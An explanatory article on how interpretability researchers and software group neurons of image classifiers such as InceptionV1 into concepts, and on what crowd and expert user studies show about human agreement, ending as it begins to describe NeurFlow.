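# Concepts found by people and by software in image networks: what user studies show

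## What are a neuron group, a concept and an interpretability user study?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "Maltese dog". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Training on labelled photographs sets the numbers in them, so no programmer writes down what a dog looks like. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the steps in the middle respond to. They often start with single components, called neurons, and collect those that seem to respond to the same thing into a neuron group. A concept is a visual pattern, such as a dog face or a car wheel, that people can recognise and that researchers claim the neuron or group detects. In an interpretability user study, researchers show neurons or groups to people, often paid workers recruited online, and measure whether they see the pattern too.

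### From photograph to activation map

Most of the networks in these studies are convolutional. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) work through the arithmetic in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture, using an image 32 pixels high and 32 wide, with three colour values per pixel. A filter is a small block of numbers, 5 × 5 × 3 in their example. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each of its 75 numbers by the value underneath, and adds up the products and a constant. The resulting number is high where that part of the image resembles the filter's pattern. Repeating this at every position where the filter fits gives a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, called an activation map. Six filters give six maps. The next layer treats the stack of six maps as an image with six values per pixel and applies its own filters to it.

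First-layer filters often learn to respond to slanted edges and opposed colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced the connections to show how a network combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog head. Another design, the transformer, has largely taken over in computer vision since 2021. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, nevertheless chose convolutional networks for their experiments, partly because practitioners still use them widely.

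Much of this research uses InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional classifier with nine main layers, named mixed3a to mixed5b. It was trained on ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The correct label is among the network's top five predictions 89.5% of the time.

For user studies, a neuron is one channel of a layer, meaning one filter and the activation map it produces. For example, *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) presents neuron 460 in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 as a detector of dog faces. Given a photograph of a dog, the neuron's activation map has high values where the face is. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses "neuron" more narrowly, for a channel at a single position.

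People can't tell from the filter itself that it detects a "dog face", because at that depth its numbers weight other maps, not pixels. So researchers use example patches. They run a large set of photographs through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and crop the parts of the top-ranked photographs that activated it. For neuron 460 the crops show dog faces, or possibly noses. Park and colleagues describe the same figure as showing a "dog face" in one place and a dog's nose in another.

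Example patches can fit several explanations of a neuron equally well. A row of dog faces, for instance, also shows noses and fur. Olah raises this problem in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* for neuron 409 in layer mixed4b of InceptionV1. The photographs that activate it show dog heads, but it might be detecting snouts, or a fur texture that only occurs on heads. To find out, he synthesises an image from scratch, adjusting it step by step so that the neuron responds more strongly. Whatever appears in the result is there because it raised the response. For this neuron, the image combined snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, so the dog-head explanation held up.

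A single synthetic image doesn't always show what a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron (number 143 in layer mixed4a) whose first synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The procedure then produced more images, pushing them to differ from one another, and some had no eyes. The neuron responded mostly to fur texture, and one of the real photographs that activated it showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

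### Many neurons for one concept, many concepts in one neuron

Neuron 483, in the same layer as neuron 460, produces high values over much the same areas of the same images. Such overlap is likely in a classifier trained on ImageNet, because it has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1 has many neurons for dog parts, including heads. Some respond to heads that face left, others to heads that face right, and neurons in later layers respond to both.

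Researchers also group neurons because studying them one at a time is slow. Olah estimated that InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons. His team had by then worked systematically on thousands of them and understood about 3,000 quite well. Park and colleagues add that studying neurons singly hides the larger picture, because someone who studies only neuron 460 will not notice that neuron 483 does nearly the same job.

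People make some groups by hand. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted the 1,056 neurons of the network's first five layers into families. For each neuron, they looked at example images, synthetic images, the earlier neurons that feed into it and the later neurons it feeds into. They wrote entire articles about some neurons and spent only a few minutes on others. They call the families "ad-hoc, human defined" and suspect that some are real, but concede that many are categories of convenience. These doubts matter when a hand-picked group serves as the standard for software.

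The other method is clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar items. *NeuroCartography* compares activation maps and groups two neurons in the same layer if their high values fall largely in the same places. Neurons 460 and 483 were grouped this way. The software selects the members, but a person still has to label the group "dog face". In two studies, from 2021 and 2023, people judged groups of both kinds.

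Both people and programs that group neurons find some that respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic neurons. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle property shared by cats and cars as the explanation, because the synthetic images for this neuron contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each recognisable as itself. If each neuron can belong to only one group, there is no good way to decide whether neuron 55 belongs with the cats or the cars.

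The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern a blend of neurons instead of one of its own. Olah and colleagues found what looks like a case of it close to neuron 460. Layer mixed4c also contains a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. Surprisingly, the next layer spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that respond mainly to dogs, instead of having another clean car detector. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same spot, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network doesn't need a separate neuron for cars.

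Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built miniature networks in which they could watch this happen. They trained a network to store five artificial patterns in only two dimensions (roughly, two neurons). When the patterns were always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each pattern was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the patterns in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

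Patterns stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one pattern is fully present, its neighbour also seems to be present at 31% strength. Rare patterns seldom occur together, so the interference causes little harm. Larger networks can fit far more patterns this way. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n.

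If a network stores more patterns than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, because the patterns cannot each have their own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this counting argument. However, polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network has more patterns than neurons. A network could store two patterns as two different blends of the same two neurons, making both neurons polysemantic even though there was room to keep the patterns separate. How much of this carries over from toy networks to InceptionV1 is uncertain, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear". Still, these ideas have led some researchers, including Colin and colleagues, to test learned blends of neurons, known as dictionary elements, alongside single neurons.

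### The intruder test

The best-known way to ask people whether the items in a group belong together comes from text analysis. A topic model is software that takes thousands of documents and produces topics, which are lists of words with a probability attached to each. Users had long assumed that these topics were meaningful, and Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised a test of that assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They picked a topic at random, took its five most probable words, and added a sixth, the intruder. The intruder had to be improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that people wouldn't reject it just because it was rare. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong.

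In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, nearly everyone picks apple because the other five are animals. In the set car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire, the words have no clear connection, so people guess. The share of people who find the true intruder therefore measures how coherent the other five words are. One topic that a model found in *New York Times* articles contained committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven out of eight people picked taxis as the intruder, although it was one of the model's words for that topic.

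Chang and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, and compared the results with the usual measure of quality, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models that predicted better tended to have less readable topics, and the kind that usually predicted best did worst with the human judges. So neither the prediction score nor the human judgments could be used in place of the other.

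Park and colleagues applied the idea to neurons. Their participants saw six sets of example patches, one set per neuron. In most trials, five of the neurons came from one group and the sixth was an intruder drawn at random from the rest of the network. In the remaining trials, all six were random. Participants selected the neurons that belonged together, if any did, instead of picking out the intruder, and they didn't know how many intruders there were. With this design, researchers can also count a second kind of mistake, leaving out a neuron that belongs.

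Suppose a group of neurons that respond to dog faces includes neurons 460 and 483, and the intruder is a neuron that responds to bottle caps. Selecting neuron 460 is a true positive, and missing it is a false negative. Leaving out the intruder is a true negative, and selecting it is a false positive. The false-positive rate, which should be low, is the number of times participants select an intruder divided by the number of times they could have. If 100 people see this set and 20 select the intruder, the rate for the set is 20%.

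A single rate doesn't show that some participants are strict and others lenient. Park and colleagues therefore score each neuron by the share of participants who included it, counting only those who thought there was a group. If neurons scoring above a threshold, say 70%, count as accepted, one can then calculate the share of true members accepted and the share of intruders accepted. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first share against the second as the threshold falls. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 if some threshold separates members from intruders perfectly and 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance.

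AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen intruder. If four members score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and two intruders score 0.5 and 0.1, there are eight pairs of member and intruder. The member scores higher in seven of them, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875.

An answer counts as correct if it matches the group as the software or the researcher made it. People who disagree lose points, even when the software put a neuron in the wrong group. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this reverses the usual arrangement, in which human labels are treated as the truth and the software is scored against them. They assume that if people do well at the task, the groups are easy to interpret.

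If people recognise a group, it follows fairly directly that its example patches look alike to human eyes. Their recognition is weaker evidence about the software, because a participant's success also depends on how different the intruder happened to look. It is hard to say that anything follows yet about the network. Participants shown only the dog heads that activate the fur neuron in mixed4a would probably have agreed on "dog head", and been wrong. Colin and colleagues define interpretability by whether people can spot a common pattern, but they separately require that whatever they test demonstrably affect the network's decisions, which they check by calculation on the network rather than by asking participants. Conversely, a user study would score a pattern that no person has learned to see as a failure, even if the network depends on it. Because a network may depend on such patterns,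 Elhage and colleagues decline to define the patterns inside a network as those that humans understand.

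## How do people find concepts in an image network by hand, and do they agree with each other?

Olah and colleagues sorted the neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 into families. The work grew out of a personal project of Chris Olah's, who wanted to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. The team had no theory of which families to expect. They compare their sorting with Mendeleev arranging the chemical elements, and with biologists classifying species before they had genetics or the theory of evolution. Such sorting can be useful long before anyone knows whether the categories are right. But anyone measuring software against hand-picked groups needs to know how far to trust those groups, which depends on how people made them and whether other people would have made the same ones.

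### Experts sorting neurons into families

In many of the families, the neurons detect the same pattern but differ in one property, such as its orientation or colour. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond where a finely detailed area borders a smooth one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that each neuron prefers a limited range of orientations and that together they cover the full circle. This gives the sorters a partial check on their work, since a gap in the circle would suggest that they had missed a neuron.

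For other families, the team had to look at the connections between neurons. The boundary detectors in layer mixed3b at first seem to be ordinary edge or curve detectors, both in synthetic images and in example photographs. Their connections show that they combine several cues for where one object ends and another begins, including the output of high-low frequency detectors in the previous layer. Someone sorting by pictures alone might well have put them in a different family.

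Sorting gets harder in deeper layers. According to *Distill*, Dynamically Typed's newsletter summary of the work, 85% of the filters in the first layer fall into two simple categories (lines and contrasting colours), while the fifth layer, mixed3b, has over a dozen complex categories. The team also could not neatly categorise many of the neurons in mixed3b. Some seem to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things, so neither a simple description (a curve, a colour) nor a specific one (a head) fits them.

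The team compared their reading with that of a program that labels a neuron by finding which human-labelled image regions best match its activation map. For neuron 372, the program's best match was a cat, while the researchers thought the neuron detected whiskers pointing left. They are probably right, since the neuron is early in the network, but the example also shows how much depends on the sorter's judgment.

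What the taxonomy lacks is an estimate of its own error. One team made it, and Olah and colleagues do not report a second group of experts sorting the same neurons independently. Even the detailed studies lean on a few members of a family. *Curve Detectors* concentrates on a single neuron, number 379 in mixed3b, because some of the experiments took considerable manual labour, and extends the core ideas to the layer's other curve detectors. (Later work disputes how complete even this family is.)

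### Crowd workers naming single neurons

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label neurons in their own words. They expected naive annotators to be less biased. The neurons came from two networks of the same design. One had learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, and the other 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs.

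The researchers first had to find which part of each photograph a neuron was responding to. They made about 5,000 copies of the photograph, each with a small patch covering a different spot, and recorded how much the neuron's response changed. A large change meant the neuron was responding to the covered spot. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, the region a neuron responded to averaged about 72 pixels across, although the architecture would allow 195.

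For each neuron, workers saw the 60 image segments that activated it most strongly. They named the common theme, marked the segments that did not fit it, and classified the theme at one of six levels, from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative scores, which a worker had to reject before submitting.

Zhou and colleagues call the share of segments that fit the name the neuron's precision. If a worker writes "lamp" and marks 12 of the 60 segments as misfits, precision is 80%. In each layer, around 60% of neurons had a precision above 75%. For the other 40% or so, at least a quarter of the neuron's strongest images did not fit the name, even though the worker could choose any name.

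Precision measures how well the name a worker chose fits the images that worker saw, not whether another worker would have chosen the same name. Zhou and colleagues report no figure for agreement between workers. A vague name also scores better than a specific one, because "animal" covers more segments than "dog".

The researchers then grouped the neurons by translating the workers' words by hand into the categories of SUN, a separate database of scenes in which people had outlined and labelled the objects. Of the 256 neurons in the scene network's last convolutional layer, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, while 115 detected no object. Each of the six lamp neurons responded to a particular type of lamp, so they could form one group or several, depending on how finely the vocabulary divides lamps.

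Unlike the InceptionV1 taxonomy, these labels were tested on new images. Zhou and colleagues used the neurons' activations to outline objects in the SUN photographs and compared the results with outlines people had drawn. For many neurons, the outlines matched very well. This is good evidence that a neuron labeled "bed" responds to beds, but weaker evidence about the grouping, because a neuron can detect lamps accurately without belonging in the same group as five other lamp neurons.

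Crowd workers can also identify concepts without examining neurons. *What do You Mean?* describes a method in which they attach concepts to the image areas that mattered to a classifier's decision, and software then tabulates the concepts for statistical analysis.

### Five people sorting the same bird photographs

Measuring agreement requires several people to sort the same material independently. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) had five annotators do this for a network that recognises bird species.

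The layer they wanted to explain has 4,096 neurons, too many to inspect for every photograph. So for each of 12 species they trained a small add-on network that reproduces the original network's score for that species from five numbers, which they call X-features. Each X-feature is a learned combination of the layer's neurons. Swapping in the add-on left accuracy unchanged for eleven species and raised it slightly for the twelfth.

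For each photograph, the researchers kept the smallest set of X-features that supplied at least 90% of the evidence in favour of the species. If three X-features contributed 6, 3.5 and 0.5 points, they would keep the first two. They then traced each X-feature they kept back to the image to make a heat map of the region responsible. They also call these heat maps activation maps, although they are not the raw output of a filter. The 691 photographs yielded 1,502 maps, or about two each.

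The annotators worked through one species at a time. The interface showed all the maps for that species without separating them by X-feature. Annotators could create, name and merge groups, move maps between them, leave a map unsorted, or discard it as noise. The researchers asked them not to create concepts that applied to only one or two images. Some annotators created such concepts anyway, and the researchers removed the groups with fewer than three maps.

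For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps without a name. Some of these maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or a patch of background. Others made sense to the annotator, but there were too few like them to form a group. Nearly every photograph had at least one named map, but most annotators named all the maps for fewer than half of the photographs. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues attribute this to each decision having one dominant X-feature, with the others too weak to produce a recognisable pattern.

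The annotators largely agreed on which maps to leave out. The most common outcome was that all five named a map, and the next most common was that none did. On average, a pair of annotators both named 79% of the maps that either one named.

#### Did the groups match the network's own units?

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also checked whether a human concept corresponded to a single X-feature. If an annotator puts ten maps under "wing" and seven of them come from the same X-feature, those seven count as matches. They define an annotator's purity score for a species as the total matches across all the annotator's concepts divided by the number of named maps. Averaged over the five annotators, purity ranged from 0.59 for the Common Tern to 0.90 for the Northern Fulmar.

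High purity partly results from having few X-features. If one X-feature produces most of the maps for a species, most maps in almost any group will come from it, however the annotator sorts them. The Northern Fulmar had 1.2 maps per photograph, the fewest of any species. The three species with the most maps per photograph all had a purity of about 0.6.

The researchers also computed purity in the other direction, as the share of named maps that belong to the most common concept for their X-feature. These scores were mostly lower, down to 0.37 for the Common Tern, where a single X-feature typically covered several things that people saw as different. This is only loosely comparable to a polysemantic neuron, because some mixing is almost inevitable when five X-features have to account for a whole species, and the researchers did not test the original 4,096 neurons.

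#### How much did the annotators agree?

Two people's groups are difficult to compare by name, because one may write "beak" where the other writes "nose". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues therefore compared the maps in each group. They counted how many maps each group of one annotator shared with each group of the other, then paired up the groups so that the pairs shared as many maps as possible. They measured agreement as the number of maps the paired groups shared, divided by the number of maps that both annotators had named.

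In a shorter workshop version, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2019) give an example in which two annotators had 56 named maps in common. One-to-one pairing matched "wing" with "open wing" (23 shared maps), "eye" with "eye" (12) and "beak" with "nose" (7). These pairs cover 42 of the 56 maps, or 0.75. The second annotator also had a group named "beak", but the pairing left it out because it was smaller.

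A looser version lets one annotator's group match several of the other's, as long as the match is a simple split. The second annotator's "eye" can then match the first one's "eye", "head" and "head and wing", and the first one's "wing" can match both "open wing" and "lower body". This accounts for 54 of the 56 maps, or 0.96.

Across all pairs of annotators and all species, agreement averaged 0.78 with one-to-one pairing and 0.91 with the looser version, so much of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the maps. Annotators agreed less on names. Weighted by shared maps, only 57% of the one-to-one matches had names with the same meaning, even with "beak" and "nose" counted as equivalent. The figure rose to 98% when one name only had to include the other, as "wing" includes "open wing".

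The averages hide large differences between species:

| Species | Maps per photograph | One-to-one agreement on groups | Matches with equivalent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged Blackbird | 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Crested Auklet | 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Northern Fulmar | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Common Tern | 2.8 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Black-capped Vireo | 1.6 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Green-tailed Towhee | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

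For the Black-capped Vireo, the annotators grouped mostly the same maps but gave the groups different names. Anyone comparing only these names would have concluded that the annotators saw different patterns.

The 0.78 figure may overstate agreement, for two reasons. First, it leaves out maps that only one of the two annotators named. If those count as disagreements, a rough calculation from the averages (0.79 × 0.78) lowers agreement to about 0.6. Second, it isn't corrected for chance. In one annotator's naming for the Black-capped Vireo, "eye" alone explained 88% of the photographs, and two people who each put nearly every map in one group will agree on most maps even if they mean different things by the group. The figures also come from a small sample of people and images, with five annotators and twelve kinds of bird.

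*User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger exercise that the same team ran later. Participants grouped image regions for two recognition tasks, and the researchers used the groups to summarise how often a network relied on each reason across a test set. These summaries needed only a small number of concepts. The researchers again found significant agreement between participants on both the concepts and the resulting explanations.

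### People organising images without a network

The bird annotators had a lot in common from the start because they looked at one species at a time, heat maps showed them where to look, and a bird has only so many parts. *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (Eschner, Kramml and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these constraints in a study of how people explore unfamiliar image collections. The study shows how much people differ when nothing narrows down what they might notice, but it used images rather than neurons, so it can't show how people would group the units of a network.

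Twenty participants, all from IT-related fields at one university, explored 100 computer-generated photographs of people in different occupations. They had about 45 minutes to report anything similar or different between the images, apart from the occupations. They could move the images around on a large touch table, and they wrote down concepts on a laptop, linking them if they wished.

The twenty participants produced 698 labels. Two of the researchers merged labels with the same meaning, such as "a man", "men" and "male", which left 343 distinct concepts. About 60% of these came from only one participant, and none came from all twenty. Even the most common concept, "male", appeared in only 15 of the 20 lists. Because labels with the same meaning had already been merged, differences in wording can't explain much of the disagreement.

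Participants also differed in how they arranged the images on the table. Thirteen placed them so that at least one concept formed a distinct cluster. Of the 111 concepts that formed clusters, 45% appeared on only one person's table. Six of the thirteen had no cluster that matched a concept they had written down. So a person may group images differently by hand than in words, although many participants were mainly trying to see as many images as possible and found it hard work to keep them in order.

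The 60% figure probably overstates how much people disagree. Someone who never wrote "glasses" might have accepted it immediately if another participant had suggested it. The study measures which concepts people think of unprompted, and 100 busy images offer many. Example patches for a single neuron offer fewer, because whatever the neuron responds to should be in all of them. Experts who sort a whole layer have an intermediate amount of choice, since they see example patches for each neuron but must decide for themselves which similarities between neurons define a family.

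### A hand-picked group as a reference point

These results make it hard to treat a hand-picked group as the right answer. If software splits one annotator's "wing" into "open wing" and "lower body", the split counts as a mistake when scored against that annotator, but it matches what the other annotator in the worked example did. Before calling such a difference an error, a researcher would want to know how much two people differ on the same neurons, which neither Olah and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues measured.

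Hand-picked groups are still a useful reference point because people agree quite well on which patterns mean anything to them and, allowing for finer and coarser divisions, on which belong together. A software group that almost nobody recognises is therefore worse for human purposes, even if no single human grouping is correct. Names are a less reliable guide because people would also disagree to some extent about what to call a hand-picked group, so a study of names needs to include both kinds of group for comparison.

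Researchers choosing groups for a crowd test are likely to pick clear ones and leave out the neurons in mixed3b that fit no family. High scores would then show how easy a clear group can be to interpret, but not how well people could sort an entire layer.

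## How does a program sort neurons into groups?

A program can sort every neuron in a layer, including the difficult ones that people tend to leave out. But it can't recognize that two neurons both detect dog faces, so its designers have to define "the same concept" as something it can calculate. NeuroCartography compares where in a photograph two neurons respond, and ConceptEvo compares which photographs they respond to. Later methods use clusters of image patches or written descriptions. Two neurons can match under one of these rules but not under another.

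### NeuroCartography's first stage: shared photographs

NeuroCartography groups neurons within a layer in two stages. In the first stage, Park and colleagues rank ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs for each neuron by the highest value each photograph produces anywhere in the neuron's activation map, and keep the top 200. They then measure the overlap between two neurons' lists with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of photographs on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. If two lists of 200 have 36 photographs in common, they contain 364 different photographs, and the similarity is 36/364, or about 0.1.

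That is more than chance would usually produce, since two random lists of 200 out of 1.2 million photographs would almost always have nothing in common. Longer lists overlap more by chance, and with a million photographs per neuron, nearly any two lists would look alike. Park and colleagues chose 200, the largest number that gave good groups in a reasonable time.

Comparing every neuron with every other takes much more computation as networks grow. A layer of 500 neurons has about 125,000 pairs, and a layer of 5,000 has about 12.5 million. NeuroCartography avoids most of these comparisons with two standard shortcuts from data mining.

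The first shortcut is min-hashing, which the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* introduces as a way to compress large sets. Suppose neuron A's top photographs are numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and neuron B's are 3, 4, 5 and 6. The program shuffles the six photographs and records, for each neuron, whichever of its own photographs comes first. If number 3 or 4 comes first overall, both neurons get the same entry. Otherwise the entries differ. All six photographs are equally likely to come first, so the chance of a match is 2/6, which is the Jaccard similarity of the two lists. After many shuffles, the share of matching entries is a good estimate of the similarity.

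With the second shortcut, locality-sensitive hashing, the program doesn't have to compare the entries of every pair of neurons. The program splits each neuron's entries into b bands of r entries. Within a band, neurons go in the same bucket if all r entries match. It groups two neurons if they share a bucket in at least one band.

The chance of that depends on their similarity, s. A single entry agrees with probability s, so a whole band agrees with probability s^r and fails to agree with probability 1 − s^r. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that at least one band agrees is therefore

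1 − (1 − s^r)^b

This assumes that the shuffles are independent of each other. Longer bands make the rule stricter, and more bands make it more lenient. NeuroCartography's first stage uses 2,000 bands of only three entries, which gives these results:

| Similarity of the two lists | Photographs in common (of 200) | Chance of sharing a bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.22 |
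| 0.1 | 36 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 67 | over 0.99 |

The first stage is lenient, since two neurons with about 26 photographs in common have an even chance of a match. When they share roughly 10 to 40 photographs, the outcome depends a good deal on luck.

Locality-sensitive hashing misses some pairs of similar items because they never share a bucket, a drawback Leskovec (2025) describes in a Stanford lecture on mining large datasets. The second stage compares only neurons that the first stage put together, so it never compares a missed pair directly. For example, two dog-face neurons that respond most to different breeds might share just 19 of their top photographs, which would give them about a one in five chance of a direct match. They could still end up in the same group through a third neuron that matches both.

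With 2,000 bands of three, each neuron needs 6,000 entries to represent a list of 200 photographs, so min-hashing saves work only by skipping pairs, not by compressing the lists. For a single layer of InceptionV1, a program could probably compare every pair exactly without much trouble, and the result would then not depend on chance. The shortcut is more useful for larger networks. In this project, most of the computing went into the activation maps, which took two runs of about five hours each on a workstation with eight graphics processors. Each of the other steps took under an hour.

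### NeuroCartography's second stage: the same place in the photograph

Neurons that respond to cars and neurons that respond to roads often share top photographs, because cars are usually on roads. The first stage may therefore group them together. NeuroCartography compares their activation maps to separate them.

The program first turns each map into a grid of yes and no, with a yes wherever the value is above zero. The similarity of two neurons on one photograph is the number of positions where both have a yes, divided by the number where at least one does. If one neuron has a yes at 40 positions and the other has a yes at only 32 of those 40, their similarity is 0.8. A car neuron and a road neuron would usually score much lower, since the car and the road take up different parts of the picture. Because the threshold is zero, the faintest positive response counts as much as the strongest,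 although Park and colleagues describe the yes positions as "highly activated".

For each first-stage group, the program pools the members' top-200 lists and draws up to 100 photographs from the pool at random. Using all 1.2 million would add little, because most photographs don't activate the neurons in question. It then runs the same hashing procedure on the grids, one photograph at a time, with positions in the grid in place of photographs. This time it uses 20 bands of 15 entries, which is much stricter. But two neurons only need to share a bucket on one of the photographs to end up in the same group:

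| Overlap of the two maps | Chance of a match on one photograph | Chance of a match on at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | over 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | over 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The last column comes from the formula, not from measurement. It assumes that the two maps overlap equally on all 100 photographs, though real overlaps vary, and that the program makes new, independent shuffles for each photograph. If the program reused the same shuffles, matches on similar-looking maps would tend to occur together, and the chance of getting at least one match would be lower than the table shows.

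Still, the any-photograph rule makes the test much looser. On one photograph, two neurons need an overlap of about 0.8 for an even chance of a match. Over 100 photographs, under the same assumptions, about 0.59 is enough. The overlap doesn't have to be consistent either. Two neurons that overlap by 0.9 on one photograph and not at all on the other 99 have a 99% chance of ending up in the same group.

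People had some influence on these automated groups because they chose the program's settings. Park and colleagues increased the number of bands until the groups stopped changing. For the length of a band, they tried 2 to 5 entries in the first stage and 2 to 30 in the second, and kept 3 and 15 because the example patches within each group then looked coherent. Participants in the user study later judged groups by the same kind of evidence. Although no one chose the members of any particular group, the researchers tuned the program towards groups that look right to people.

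The program forms some groups that a person sorting by hand might not think to look for. In layer mixed5b, for example, it put together neurons 86, 113, 289 and 337, which all respond to watermarks, the faint lettering that photo agencies print across their pictures. It also splits some families that people keep together. Several curve detectors shared enough photographs to pass the first stage, but the second stage separated them because each responds to its own orientation and so to different positions in the picture.

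### ConceptEvo: neurons as points in a shared space

NeuroCartography groups neurons one layer at a time and cannot match neurons in one network with those in another. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces ConceptEvo, a system that removes both limits. The team, which overlaps heavily with NeuroCartography's, wanted to follow what neurons detect while a network is still in training and to compare different training runs.

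ConceptEvo starts with one well-trained network, the base model, and finds the ten photographs that activate each neuron most strongly. It gives each neuron a position in an abstract space with 30 dimensions, known as an embedding, and moves neurons closer together if they have some of these photographs in common. It doesn't use information about where in a photograph a neuron responds.

Next, for each photograph, the program lists the neurons that have it in their top ten, shuffles the list, and pairs each neuron with the next one. If the shuffled list is C, A, D, B, the pairs are C–A, A–D and D–B. The program repeats this several times with new shuffles. Neurons that share many photographs are paired more often, so the program pulls them together more often.

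All positions are random at the start. To adjust them, the program uses the inner product of two neurons' positions, which it gets by multiplying the positions coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The inner product is large when both positions lie far out in the same direction. For a pair of neurons n and m, the program reduces the penalty

−log σ(v_n · v_m) − Σ log(1 − σ(v_n · v_r)) − Σ log(1 − σ(v_m · v_r))

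Here v_n is the position of neuron n, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each sum runs over three neurons r picked at random. The first term falls as the pair's inner product rises, from about 2.13 at −2 to 0.69 at 0 and 0.13 at 2. The other terms push the pair away from the random neurons. Without them, the program could reduce the penalty by placing all the neurons in the same direction. Word2Vec, a well-known program that places words near each other if they occur in similar contexts, uses the same method.

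A neuron that responds to both cats and cars will share some photographs with cat neurons and others with car neurons, so it ends up somewhere between the two groups. Two neurons that share no photographs can also end up close together if both share photographs with a third.

#### Adding other networks

If the program built a separate embedding for every network, neurons' positions couldn't be compared across networks. The same arrangement of neurons could come out rotated or mirrored, because only their relative positions matter. Park and colleagues show this with NeuroCartography's embedding, where the car neurons of one network shift and flip between stages of training.

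ConceptEvo gets around this by using photographs to link the networks. It gives each photograph a position in the space, chosen so that the average position of a neuron's top ten photographs is as close as possible to the neuron's position. Averaging is meant to keep what the ten photographs have in common, such as car wheels, and cancel out differences, such as the cars' colours and backgrounds. To place a neuron from another network, or from an earlier version of the same network, the program averages the positions of that neuron's top ten photographs.

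The link between networks only works if the photographs have positions, and a photograph gets one this way only if it is in the top ten of at least one base-model neuron. The researchers therefore used a random tenth of ImageNet, about 120,000 photographs, to make overlaps between networks more likely. They placed the remaining photographs by a similar pairing method, pulling two photographs together if they strongly activate some of the same neurons. They acknowledge that the averaging is a simplification, since concepts might combine in ways that an average doesn't capture.

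Park and colleagues grouped the neurons by running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on these positions. It places a chosen number of centres in the space, assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its neurons, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Every neuron gets exactly one group, including the cat-and-car neuron between two clusters. The number of centres determines how broad the groups are, but Park and colleagues don't report it.

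ConceptEvo also uses its embedding differently from NeuroCartography, which has a very similar one. NeuroCartography's embedding covers neurons from every layer and is meant to show which concepts are related, so neurons for dog faces and dog tails should be close together. NeuroCartography groups neurons by their activation maps instead. ConceptEvo forms its groups from the embedding, so closeness has to mean that two neurons detect the same concept. Using only ten photographs per neuron probably helps, since a face neuron and a tail neuron are less likely to share their top ten photographs than their top 200. But the method doesn't check whether two neurons respond to the same part of the dog.

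### NeurFlow: splitting a neuron before grouping it

NeuroCartography and ConceptEvo both group neurons as whole units, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars doesn't fit well in any group. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) first divides what each neuron responds to and then groups the parts.

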